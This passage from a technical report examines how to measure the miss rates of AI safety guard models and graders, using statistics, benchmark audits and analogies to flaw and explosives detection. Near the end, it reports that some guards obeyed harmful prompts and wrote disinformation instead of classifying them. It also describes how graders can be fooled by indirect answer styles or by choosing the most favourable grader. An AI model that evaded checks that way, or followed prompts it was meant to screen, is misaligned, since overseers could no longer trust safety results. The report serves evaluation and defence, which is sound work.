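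Wrong labels can distort recall in either direction. Suppose annotators label a full day of the chatbot's messages, and the guard catches 950 of the 1,000 that are actually suicidal. If the annotators miss the same 50 messages as the guard, perhaps because the slang is unfamiliar to both, measured recall is 950 out of 950, or 100%.

Now suppose they find all 1,000 but also wrongly mark only one in every 1,000 safe messages as suicidal. That adds 999 false cases. The guard would flag about 10 of these safe messages by mistake, so its measured recall would be 960 out of 1,999, or 48%, about half what it would be with correct labels.

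Messages wrongly marked as suicidal are fairly easy to correct, because somebody can recheck every message with that label. Suicidal messages that annotators overlooked are harder to find, and the deployer needs annotators who know how its users talk. A deployer with a 1% target miss rate can tolerate very few mistakes of either kind.

### The CourtGuard audit

The public datasets behind many published scores have doubtful labels too. Suleymanov and colleagues looked at cases in eight test sets where CourtGuard disagreed with the existing label, and changed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in their sample of BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in their sample of ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot.

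One BeaverTails answer described foxglove as a garden plant that contains a heart drug and is toxic in large amounts. The auditors changed its label from "unsafe" to "safe" because the answer warned about the poison rather than encouraging anyone to take it.

The researchers then scored every system again on all 1,785 items:

| System | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, revised labels |
|---|---|---|
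| Llama Guard 4 | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 81.1% | 85.3% |
| Panel of voting judges (Llama) | 85.7% | 89.2% |
| CourtGuard (GPT-OSS, two rounds) | 85.5% | 90.7% |

On BeaverTails alone, gpt-oss-safeguard rose from 57% to 71% without any change to the guard.

The audit is poor evidence that CourtGuard is the best system, because CourtGuard's creators chose which labels to review based on where it disagreed with them. Almost every change turned a CourtGuard error into a correct answer. Nobody reviewed the cases where CourtGuard and the original annotators were wrong together. The voting panel was narrowly ahead on the original labels, and CourtGuard took the lead only after the revision. The auditors also knew CourtGuard's reasoning when they judged the labels, which may have swayed them.

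The true share of wrong labels in BeaverTails could be higher than 14.67%, because the audit skipped the labels that CourtGuard agreed with. It could also be lower, because Suleymanov and colleagues accept that a changed label does not prove the original was mistaken. For instance, ToxicChat labels the user's message, but the auditors judged the chatbot's reply, so a toxic message with an empty reply went from harmful to safe. BeaverTails' own annotators agreed on only 81.68% of safety verdicts.

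Three people unanimously rejected about one label in seven in each of two widely used datasets. Small differences between vendors' scores on such datasets are therefore unconvincing. A deployer checking its own labels should have auditors review a random sample without seeing the guard's verdicts. The sample should include labels that match those verdicts.

### A sample requirement

A deployer in a hurry might write this for the companion chatbot:

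> The guard must accurately detect self-harm content in real time, with minimal false alarms.

No guard could fail this requirement, because it doesn't specify whose content it covers, what counts as self-harm or how many misses are too many. In the longer, testable version, the 99% recall comes from the 1% target miss rate derived earlier, and the other figures are illustrative.

> 1. **Definition.** The guard flags any message in which a user states or implies a present wish to die, thoughts of suicide, or a plan for it. The definition includes slang, indirect statements and jokes that may be serious. It excludes fiction, news and general questions, unless the user also implies a personal wish to die. An annex gives 100 borderline examples with verdicts.
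> 2. **Input.** The guard reads text in English and Spanish, up to 4,000 characters a message, with the previous 10 messages.
> 3. **Configuration.** The requirement applies to the model version, policy text, software and threshold listed in the configuration index.
> 4. **Accuracy.** The guard flags at least 99% of messages that meet the definition, in each language and among users under 18. It passes at least 95% of other messages. Two clinicians label the test messages separately, and a third settles disagreements.
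> 5. **Response time.** The guard returns a verdict within half a second for 99.9% of messages at peak load.
> 6. **Failure.** The service treats a message as flagged and records the failure if the message is too long, or if the guard returns an error, an unreadable verdict or nothing within one second.
> 7. **Action.** After a flag, the chatbot asks how the user is and gives the details of a crisis service.

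Under item 6, if one message in 1,000 timed out, the service would add 1,000 flags a day. That is tolerable only because the response in item 7 is so mild. If the response were more drastic, the deployer would need a different rule for timeouts, such as a second attempt with a backup guard.

Item 2 does not cover images or voice messages, and the definition leaves out users who are worried about a friend. The deployer must either block these cases or write separate requirements for them.

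Before testing any guard, the deployer can give its clinicians item 1 and a few hundred difficult messages. If the clinicians often disagree about which messages meet the definition, the deployer should rewrite the definition first.

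## Measuring how often the guard model misses

Under the sample requirement, the guard model must flag at least 99% of suicidal messages. A deployer can test only a tiny part of what its users might write, so it needs to know how many harmful messages to try and what the result would prove. Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks have dealt with the same problem for decades. They use ultrasound, X-rays or electric currents, which leave the part undamaged. A missed crack can bring down an aircraft, while a false call may mean scrapping a sound part.

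### How inspectors measure missed cracks

Inspectors demonstrate how well they find flaws by examining specimens whose flaws are already known. In ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data*, a miss is an existing flaw that the inspector fails to find during such a demonstration. The probability of detection is the fraction of flaws of a given size that the inspector can expect to find. Large cracks are usually easier to find than small ones, so the probability normally rises from near zero towards one as crack size increases.

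AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a chapter of an online engineering handbook, describes two ways to run the test. Engineers can fit a curve to results from cracks of many sizes, or test a single size and count hits and misses. For the curve, they can follow the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which offers guidance rather than requirements. Fitting the curve takes at least 40 to 60 artificial flaws, according to the *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021).

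The single-size test is simpler. NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023) covers parts for which engineers must demonstrate flaw detection quantitatively. Koshti and colleagues, writing for the previous edition, explain that engineers must show with 95% confidence that an inspector using a particular method finds at least 90% of flaws of the target size. Inspectors call this criterion "90/95" and can meet it by finding all the flaws in 29 specimens.

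The number 29 comes from a short calculation. Suppose an inspector finds only 90% of such flaws. The chance of finding all 29 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

An inspector who is no better than 90% would therefore pass less than 5% of the time. With 28 specimens, the chance of passing would be 5.2%, slightly too high.

The 95% describes how rarely the test passes a poor inspector, not the probability that this inspector is good. The 90% is a modest standard. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that inspectors may find only about nine in 10 flaws of that size, so a single inspection reduces the risk of disaster by a factor of about 10.

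Several of the inspectors' habits would improve guard testing. They qualify a method together with the person using it, and a deployer should likewise test the guard with the policy text and threshold it will actually use. Inspectors also include specimens without flaws to measure false calls. The examples from Koshti and colleagues allow false calls on 1% of these specimens, again with 95% confidence.

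Inspectors also worry that artificial flaws may not resemble real ones. A laser-cut notch may return a different signal from a crack that grew in service, so engineers work out how the two signals relate. Guard tests have the same weakness when contractors or language models write the harmful messages. A deployer should at least compare the guard's scores on these messages with its scores on real ones.

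The comparison fails in one important respect, because messages have no equivalent of crack size. A 90/95 result at one size is useful because inspectors expect to find larger, more dangerous cracks at least as often, and a NASA procedure checks that they do. Suicidal messages that signal greater danger can be harder to detect. Someone who writes "I've found a home for the dog and everything is sorted" may be in greater danger than someone who writes "I want to die", but a guard is less likely to flag the first message. A deployer could ask clinicians to sort test messages by how openly they express the wish to die, then report recall at each level.

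### How many harmful items the guard must catch

The calculation works for any miss rate. If the guard's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of catching all *n* harmful items is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. To rule out a miss rate of *m* or worse with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough items to push that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *m*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*)

For a 5% miss rate, this gives 58.4, so the guard must catch 59 items out of 59. For 1% it must catch all of 299 items, and for 0.1% all of 2,995. Dividing 3 by the miss rate closely approximates these numbers.

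If the guard misses an item or two, the tester needs a larger set to reach the same conclusion:

| Miss rate to rule out | Items needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The last two columns add the probabilities of one and two misses to the probability of none. NIST, the US measurement institute, publishes methods for calculating such confidence bounds.

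The deployer's earlier assumptions affect how many test items it needs. The companion chatbot's target miss rate was 1% if the deployer assumed that the main model and the guard failed independently, and 0.1% if it gave the main model no credit. A deployer that can justify assuming independence needs about a tenth as many test items.

All the items in the table are harmful. Only one in 1,000 of the chatbot's messages expresses suicidal intent, so annotators would have to read about 299,000 messages to find 299 that do. This is the main reason testers invent messages.

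The tester has to choose the number of items and the permitted misses in advance. Suppose the tester plans for 299 items, sees one miss, and adds 174 more to reach the 473 in the next column. This gives a guard that misses too often a second chance to pass, so the result no longer carries 95% confidence. Repeating the whole test has the same effect. A guard with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-item test, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts on fresh items. A regulator therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

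Small tests are also more likely to fail good guards. A guard that misses only 0.1% of harmful items would still fail the 299-item test about a quarter of the time, because a single miss is enough. It would fail a 628-item test that permits two misses only about 3% of the time, while a guard at the 1% limit would be about equally likely to pass either test. A vendor that is confident in its product should therefore prefer the larger test.

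### Separate groups and near-copies

Each group that matters needs its own test. The sample requirement covers English and Spanish, and users above and below 18, which makes four groups. Proving a miss rate under 1% for each group takes 1,196 items in total, with no misses. Doing the same for 14 categories of harm in eight languages takes 33,488 items.

Pooling the groups would take fewer test items but could hide a serious weakness. If 280 of the 299 items were in English and 19 in Spanish, a perfect score would show only that the guard misses less than about 15% of Spanish messages.

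Requiring a pass in every group doesn't make a bad guard more likely to qualify, since it must still pass the test for the group it handles badly. But it does make a good guard more likely to fail. The guard with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass all four 299-item tests only 30% of the time, so a deployer with many groups will probably need larger tests that allow a few misses.

The calculations also assume that each item is a separate trial. Testers often stretch a small collection by rewriting each message several times, and a guard that misses one version will probably miss others. Statisticians estimate how many independent items such a collection is worth with this formula:

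effective items = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of items, *k* is the number of versions of each original, and *ρ* runs from 0, if the guard's results on the versions are unrelated, to 1, if it always catches or misses them together. Suppose a tester writes 30 messages and makes 10 versions of each. If *ρ* is 1, the 300 items give only as much information as 30 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out miss rates above about 10%, rather than above 1%. If *ρ* is 0.5, they give as much information as about 55, which rules out miss rates above about 5%. Ruling out miss rates above 1% would then take about 1,645 items.

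Testing several wordings of the same request is still worthwhile. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues that testing only one wording hides how much a model's behaviour depends on wording. The tester should report how many original requests the set contains and not count every rewording as new evidence.

### Why an F1 score is not a miss rate

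Developers often summarise a guard's performance in one number, the F1 score. It combines recall with precision, which is the share of the guard's flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guards with very different miss rates can have the same F1 score, on which 1 is perfect. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe messages. One guard misses 300 harmful messages and raises no false alarms. Another misses 50 and raises 357 false alarms. Both score 0.82, although the first misses six times as many harmful messages.

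F1 also depends on how common harmful content is in the test. The guard in the running example, with 95% recall and 99% specificity, would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test that was half harmful and 0.16 on the chatbot's own traffic, where false alarms far outnumber correct flags. It would miss 5% of the harmful content in both cases.

Pooling different harms into one recall figure can hide a guard's failure on one of them. If a test has 1,000 harmful items and only 40 concern suicide, a guard could miss all 40 and still have 96% recall. A deployer with a duty towards suicidal users should ask the vendor how many suicidal messages were in the test and how many the guard missed.

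### How testers compare guards now

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis compared specialist guards, a moderation service from OpenAI and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts used | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written examples |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% toxic |
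| XSTest | 450 | 200 unsafe prompts, and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words |

Artificial Analysis's main result is each guard's average F1 score across datasets. Each dataset has equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also plots recall against specificity, which is more useful to a deployer. Some guards caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more safe ones, and others did the reverse. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best, and that in high-stakes uses, recall on the relevant harms matters more than overall F1.

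For the companion chatbot, the comparison can help in drawing up a shortlist but cannot establish a miss rate for suicidal messages, because Artificial Analysis averages recall over everything the datasets label unsafe. Even a perfect score on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts would rule out only miss rates above about 1.5%, and only for that mixture of harms. The comparison also left out chatbots' replies, so it provides little evidence of how well the guards would grade safety tests. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and several of its guards were included, although Artificial Analysis did the analysis independently.

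*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* used far more material, 79,331 samples from four datasets. The best of the 14 guards, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen's guard, had 84% recall, and some larger guards missed up to 75% of unsafe content. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, but differing definitions of unsafe content might explain part of them. For example, the benchmark counts profanity as harmful, so a guard whose policy allows swearing would be marked as missing content it was meant to allow. The results still give deployers good reason to doubt any claim of 99% recall that hasn't been tested on their own kind of content.

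Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of input. *TRACE* (2026) tests guards on prompts, final answers and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests guards that handle several media. It includes harmless material because most multimedia datasets consist largely of unsafe requests, which would favour a guard that flags too much. GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines 40 datasets and includes French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's own guards took six of the top 10 places. A guard can outrank its competitors and still have a miss rate far above 1%.

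### How a grader's misses hide unsafe answers

When a guard grades a safety test, its misses lower the unsafe rate that the tester reports. Suppose the company behind the companion chatbot will release a new model only if no more than 1.5% of its answers are unsafe. The tester collects 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe, so the model should fail. The guard has 60% recall and raises no false alarms, so it flags 120 answers. The tester reports 1.2%, and the model passes.

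Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because even with a million the tester would still report about 1.2%, just more precisely. Any grader with recall below 75% would pass this model. The automatic checks behind China's 90% pass mark have the same weakness.

False alarms raise the reported rate. If the same grader had 99.2% specificity, it would also flag about 78 safe answers, and the tester would report just under 2%. That total would be almost right, but only because the misses and false alarms happened to nearly cancel out. Four in 10 of the flagged answers would be safe. A developer that used the flags to find and fix faults would waste effort on those answers and never see the 80 unsafe ones that the grader passed.

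A tester who knows the grader's recall and specificity can correct for both errors. If *p* is the true unsafe rate, *R* is recall and *S* is specificity, the reported rate *q* is:

*q* = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *S*)

The first term counts the unsafe answers that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

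*p* = (*q* + *S* − 1) / (*R* + *S* − 1)

In the example, 0.012 / 0.6 is 0.02, the true rate of 2%.

### What the correction cannot repair

The tester has to estimate recall from a limited number of unsafe answers. If the grader caught 12 out of 20, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81% (the 95% confidence interval), and the corrected unsafe rate could be from 1.5% to 3.3%. If it caught 120 out of 200, the range for the corrected rate narrows to 1.8% to 2.3%, clearly over the limit. Both ranges for the corrected rate leave out the smaller uncertainty in the reported 1.2%.

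Specificity matters even more when unsafe answers are rare. In the example, a specificity of 99.5% instead of 100% would reduce the corrected rate from 2% to 1.2%, and the model would pass. A specificity of 98.5% would make the corrected rate negative. To show that specificity is above 99.5%, the tester would need about 600 safe answers with no false alarms.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats approval as a statistical test of whether a model's unsafe rate exceeds a limit when the grader makes mistakes. A regulator could apply the same idea by adjusting the pass mark. If a grader had no false alarms and its recall was known to be 60%, the reported unsafe rate would have to be 0.9% or lower to meet a 1.5% limit. If the 60% were an estimate from 200 unsafe answers, recall could be as low as 53%, so a cautious regulator would lower the pass mark to 0.8%. Testers would therefore have a good reason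 to measure recall carefully, because a more precise estimate would allow a more lenient pass mark.

More seriously, recall can change with the model under test. Suppose the developer trains a new version whose unsafe answers are politer and less direct. If the grader catches only 40% of them, the reported rate falls from 1.2% to 0.8% while the true rate stays at 2%. Correcting for the old recall would give 1.3%, which is inside the limit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al.) warns that a model can appear robust only because its style of answering leads judges to miss harmful content.

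*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* inadvertently shows that a grader's error rates do not always transfer from one set of answers to another. On 859 answers with human labels, the graders missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, they would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers in the benchmark. They flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks, for which the correction formula gives a negative rate of unsafe answers. The graders must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the labelled set contained more difficult answers. A tester should therefore check the grader on a random sample of answers from the model under test, including answers that the grader passed.

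### How often safety graders are wrong

Studies often describe graders' errors too favourably. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, reports a good check on its grader. People labelled 500 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or knowing which model had written each answer. They disagreed with the grader on 46. The grader had wrongly flagged 43 safe answers, typically refusals that went on to explain the danger, and passed three unsafe ones.

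The paper gives the false negative rate as 3/500, or 0.6%. But people judged only 186 of the 500 answers unsafe, so the miss rate is 3/186, or 1.6%. With so few unsafe answers, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. This is still a good result, but a regulator that accepted the 0.6% figure would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of almost three.

Agreement between graders can be just as misleading. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, two graders judged whether a chatbot's answers provided useful harmful content. They gave the same verdict on 95.2% of answers, but the kappa statistic was only 0.67. These figures imply that each grader marked roughly 8% of answers unsafe and passed about 30% of the answers the other had marked unsafe. The graders agreed so often mainly because most answers were obviously safe. The main grader agreed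 more closely with people, with a kappa of 0.86.

Schwinn and colleagues found that for some kinds of harmful request, four judges agreed almost completely with one another but consistently disagreed with people. Neither combining the judges nor changing their thresholds solved the problem. When all the other judges got an answer wrong, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time. Judges probably do better in ordinary use, because the experiment included only answers that an earlier judge had flagged. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to use a second judge as the only check on the first.

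Graders also vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 configurations of language models as graders of conversations between people and AI companions. On harmless conversations, one small Qwen model raised false alarms 3% of the time, GPT-5.4 26%, and one Mistral model 90%. A low rate alone doesn't show that a grader is good, since one that flags almost nothing also raises few false alarms. A developer that graded its companion chatbot with the Mistral model would learn very little about which conversations were dangerous.

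The choice of grader can therefore decide a test's result. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* likewise reports that judges often reach contrasting verdicts on the same input. A company that tried several graders and reported the most favourable result could pass a model without improving it, so the tester should name the grader before grading begins.

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a new group of fast, cheap classifiers that companies use for grading, often at the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits the task. A tester can choose a better threshold on one set of labelled answers, but must then measure recall on a different set. Recall measured on the first set will look better than it is, because the threshold was chosen to fit those answers.

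Small decisions in the grading software can also create misses. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of ways to run language models more cheaply, used Llama Guard 3 to grade 213,816 answers. The software showed the guard only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer and counted any unreadable verdict as safe. The guard gave only one unreadable verdict, when it put a stray letter before "unsafe", so counting it as safe hardly affected the results. *SafeStart* helpfully published the count, since readers could not otherwise tell how often this rule had applied.

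### How AILuminate checks its graders

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark gives AI systems one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on the share of their answers that break its safety standard. An ensemble of language models labels each answer as meeting or breaking the standard. Some of these models are guard models that MLCommons trained further for this task.

MLCommons checks the ensemble's verdicts against human labels. *AILuminate* describes a sample in which three raters labelled each answer and the majority set the final label. MLCommons used these labels to train the graders and to choose how to combine their verdicts. It prioritised a low miss rate and repeatable results, so the graders raise many false alarms. For the jailbreak benchmark, nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on a measure of reliability), but only one person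 labelled the rest. All 859 answers came from just 15 original prompts, so they provide much less independent evidence than 859 unrelated answers would. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* acknowledges that the error rates are well above target and promises a larger set of labels for the next version.

MLCommons does not disclose which models are in the ensemble or the rules for combining them. If developers had the ensemble, they could use it as a guard in their own products and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from testing the graders. MLCommons publishes error rates for the jailbreak graders. A regulator could ask for the same figures for each harm and language, or have a trusted laboratory test the graders privately.

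*AILuminate* identifies grader error as the largest source of uncertainty in its scores. MLCommons uses the graders' miss and false alarm rates to calculate each system's highest and lowest plausible scores, and this range can span more than one grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cautions that a system with a good grade presents no more risk than the reference models but is not risk-free.

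Most of the grades compare a system with a reference score from models that anyone can obtain. A system with less than half the reference's unsafe rate is "Very Good", one with about the same rate is "Good", and one with between 1.5 and three times the rate is "Fair". If the graders make the same mistakes on the system and the reference models, the errors largely cancel out.

The graders' errors don't cancel out if they find one system's unsafe answers harder to recognise than the other's. Suppose 3% of a system's answers are unsafe, compared with 2% for the reference, so the system should be rated "Fair". If the graders catch 60% of its unsafe answers but 90% of the reference's, and raise no false alarms, both will score 1.8% and the system will be rated "Good".

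"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed limit, 0.1% unsafe answers. A system that gave no unsafe answers would still miss this grade if the graders wrongly flagged more than one safe answer in 1,000. If the graders raised no false alarms but caught only 60% of unsafe answers, a system could have an unsafe rate of almost 0.17% and still be graded "Excellent".

Ordinary raters may overlook unacceptable chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm, so their judgments may not be good enough to serve as the correct answers. MLCommons therefore commissioned Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford University, to apply psychiatric expertise to the replies. Brainstorm's method first classifies how suicidal the user seems, then judges the reply in light of that classification. If clinicians find unsafe replies that ordinary raters passed, the graders' true miss rate for this harm is higher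 than a comparison with ordinary raters would show.

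## Testing for attackers and unfamiliar content

A guard model's miss rate on ordinary traffic may not hold for people trying to get past it, and a larger random sample does not solve this.

If a guard catches 99% of a random sample of harmful messages, the 1% it misses may have something in common, such as a phrasing it never recognises. Ordinary users rarely use that phrasing, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time and tell others, so the guard may miss nearly everything those people send. Testers could not have predicted this from the sample, because attackers decide how often the phrasing occurs.

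Guards also miss unfamiliar content when nobody is trying to deceive them, such as new slang, a language scarce in the training data, or a kind of request that did not exist when the developer trained the guard. If some type of content makes up one in 10,000 harmful messages, a random sample of 299 harmful messages has only a 3% chance of including it. Unfamiliar wording is probably a bigger problem than attackers for the companion chatbot, since most suicidal users are not trying to fool anyone, while attackers matter more for an image generator.

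Testers therefore have to seek out or write such content. Their results can show that a weakness exists, but can't be used to estimate the miss rate in service, because nobody knows how often attackers will use each approach. If the testers find no weakness, they may simply have lacked skill or time, so a test report should state who the testers were and how long they tried.

### Ten guards on new prompts

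*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guards, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Each guard classified 1,445 English prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were created by Young for the study.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

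Young suggests two explanations. One is overfitting, where a guard learns the typical features of public test prompts instead of how to recognise harm more generally. The other is contamination, where the guard was trained on the test prompts. Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination and that the two sets of prompts may differ. The new prompts were less openly harmful than many of the public ones, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed, so a guard that had seen neither set would probably also do worse on the new prompts.

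The two sets also contain different shares of harmless prompts, which distorts the comparison. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that passes almost everything therefore scores much better on the public set. The study's totals make it possible to work out roughly how many harmful prompts each guard caught:

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
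|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The last two columns are ranges because the totals do not show how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each guard got right. On harmful prompts alone, the drop is just as large for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, but Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears because it missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets.

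Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard against new attacks. Granite-Guardian did catch more of them, but it correctly passed only 65.7% of harmless prompts. A small drop in accuracy on new attacks doesn't by itself show that a guard is good, since one that guessed at random would have no drop. Young also suggests that a guard whose accuracy stays stable under different prompt templates may generalise better. Qwen3Guard is a counterexample, because its accuracy varied by only one point across seven templates, yet it had the largest drop.

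Two guards sometimes did what the harmful prompt asked instead of classifying it. Young found this in about 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The output included disinformation articles and instructions that the guards should have blocked. The percentages are approximate because Young used an automated search for long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand. Young suspects that some prompts trigger behaviour left over from the general-purpose assistants the guards were built on.

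If the deployer's software discarded everything except the guard's verdict, users would not see this text, but the software would still have no verdict to act on. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so more than a third apparently fall under the deployer's rule for unreadable verdicts.

### Do newer guards do better?

Some newer guards do better on unfamiliar content, but the 2026 results don't show a general improvement. *GuardNet* (2026) reports the worst failure. It tested several detectors on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and one had an F1 score of zero, meaning it caught none of the harmful prompts. These attacks had appeared after that detector's release. Most guards did fairly well on the same benchmark in Young's study, which used it as one of its public datasets. Whether a prompt is new to a guard therefore depends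 on when the developer trained it, so a tester should ask for that date.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a new guard called TrajSafe. Its developers tested it on harmful tasks from a dataset not used in training. With one chatbot, the rate of harmful outcomes was 73% without a guard, 33% with the better of two gpt-oss-safeguard setups and 15% with TrajSafe. This is a large reduction in harm on unfamiliar material, but the developers ran the test themselves, and 15% is still far too high for a guard that works alone.

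Neither study repeated Young's new prompts, so they cannot show whether today's guards would pass that particular test.

### Other languages

Changing the language is a simple way to make content unfamiliar. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards for software agents. Each guard read the user's request and the agent's previous steps, then judged whether the next step was safe. They translated the request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, but left the steps and the correct verdicts unchanged. They also measured how much each guard's verdicts varied when they changed only the spacing.

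Most of the small and purpose-built guards changed more verdicts than this ordinary variation could explain, and generally more in the rarer languages. The kind of error tended to depend on the guard's size. Some small guards missed more attacks, such as Nemotron Nano 9B, which lost 3.1 points of recall in German and 7.4 in Amharic. Mid-sized guards kept their recall, but several blocked more safe steps, by up to 5 points.

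A small average change can hide large changes for individual instructions. After the researchers translated one instruction into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of the steps for that instruction, up from 12%. Rewording the requests in English had less effect than translating them, so a deployer that tested many English phrasings would probably miss the problem.

The large commercial models were much more stable. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant change in the three languages it was tested in, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five. But Gemini also gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request. Its stability apparently came from not using the request, so it might not flag an action that is harmless in itself but isn't what the user asked for.

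Other studies give further reason not to rely on English tests. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guards scored highest in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 97 out of 100. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* found that guards' scores also changed when identical policies were written in Farsi instead of English.

Chat models have made clearer progress. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual safety test on 13 recent chat models and found that the gap between common and rare languages had largely closed for the leading models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which also tested chat models rather than guards, found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in rarer languages. A deployer can't assume that its guard has improved in the same way as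 the chatbot it protects, or that the rarest language will always be the weakest.

### How the United States certifies explosives detectors

Airport security officials have long had to approve detectors that people try to deceive. A 1990 law, now in the U.S. Code, lets the government require an explosives detector only after the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has certified it. The detector must work under "realistic air carrier operating conditions" and find the types and amounts of explosive that attackers would probably use to destroy an aircraft. The TSA must base its decision on tests it designed in consultation with outside scientists.

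Until certified detectors are available, the law also lets the TSA help airports deploy other approved devices that would significantly improve security. The TSA must then require certified equipment to replace them once it becomes available. A regulator could similarly allow the best current guard model for a limited time without declaring it adequate.

The FAA ran the scheme before the TSA existed. The public part of the FAA's *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998) requires a detector to work automatically, process at least 450 bags an hour and find explosives whatever their shape or position. The FAA withheld the list of explosives, the required detection rates, the limits on false alarms and the description of the test objects. Manufacturers with the right clearance could ask to see the full text. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) still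 restricts access to performance specifications, test procedures and test results.

A 1993 protocol for testing explosives detectors, which the National Research Council helped develop, explains how to keep the manufacturer from influencing the result. The FAA supplies the bags and the explosives. The manufacturer can examine the kinds of bag in the test to calibrate its machine, but it doesn't learn where the explosives will be or how often they will appear. It cannot change the settings once testing begins. An independent observer looks for flaws in the plan and possible bias.

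Under the protocol, the FAA also describes any countermeasures by attackers that the machine should face. If the machine's performance depends on where the explosive is in the bag, the FAA should consider further tests with the explosive where it is hardest to detect. A guard test could follow the same rule. When testers find a type of content that the guard handles badly, they should test it more heavily and report the result separately.

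Airports would rarely allow real explosives, so the main tests took place at a dedicated site with a standard set of bags. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 1994 report from Congress's audit office, found that the certification process did not adequately test the performance and reliability of new systems. The FAA did not want to require airport trials for certification because they would add time and cost.

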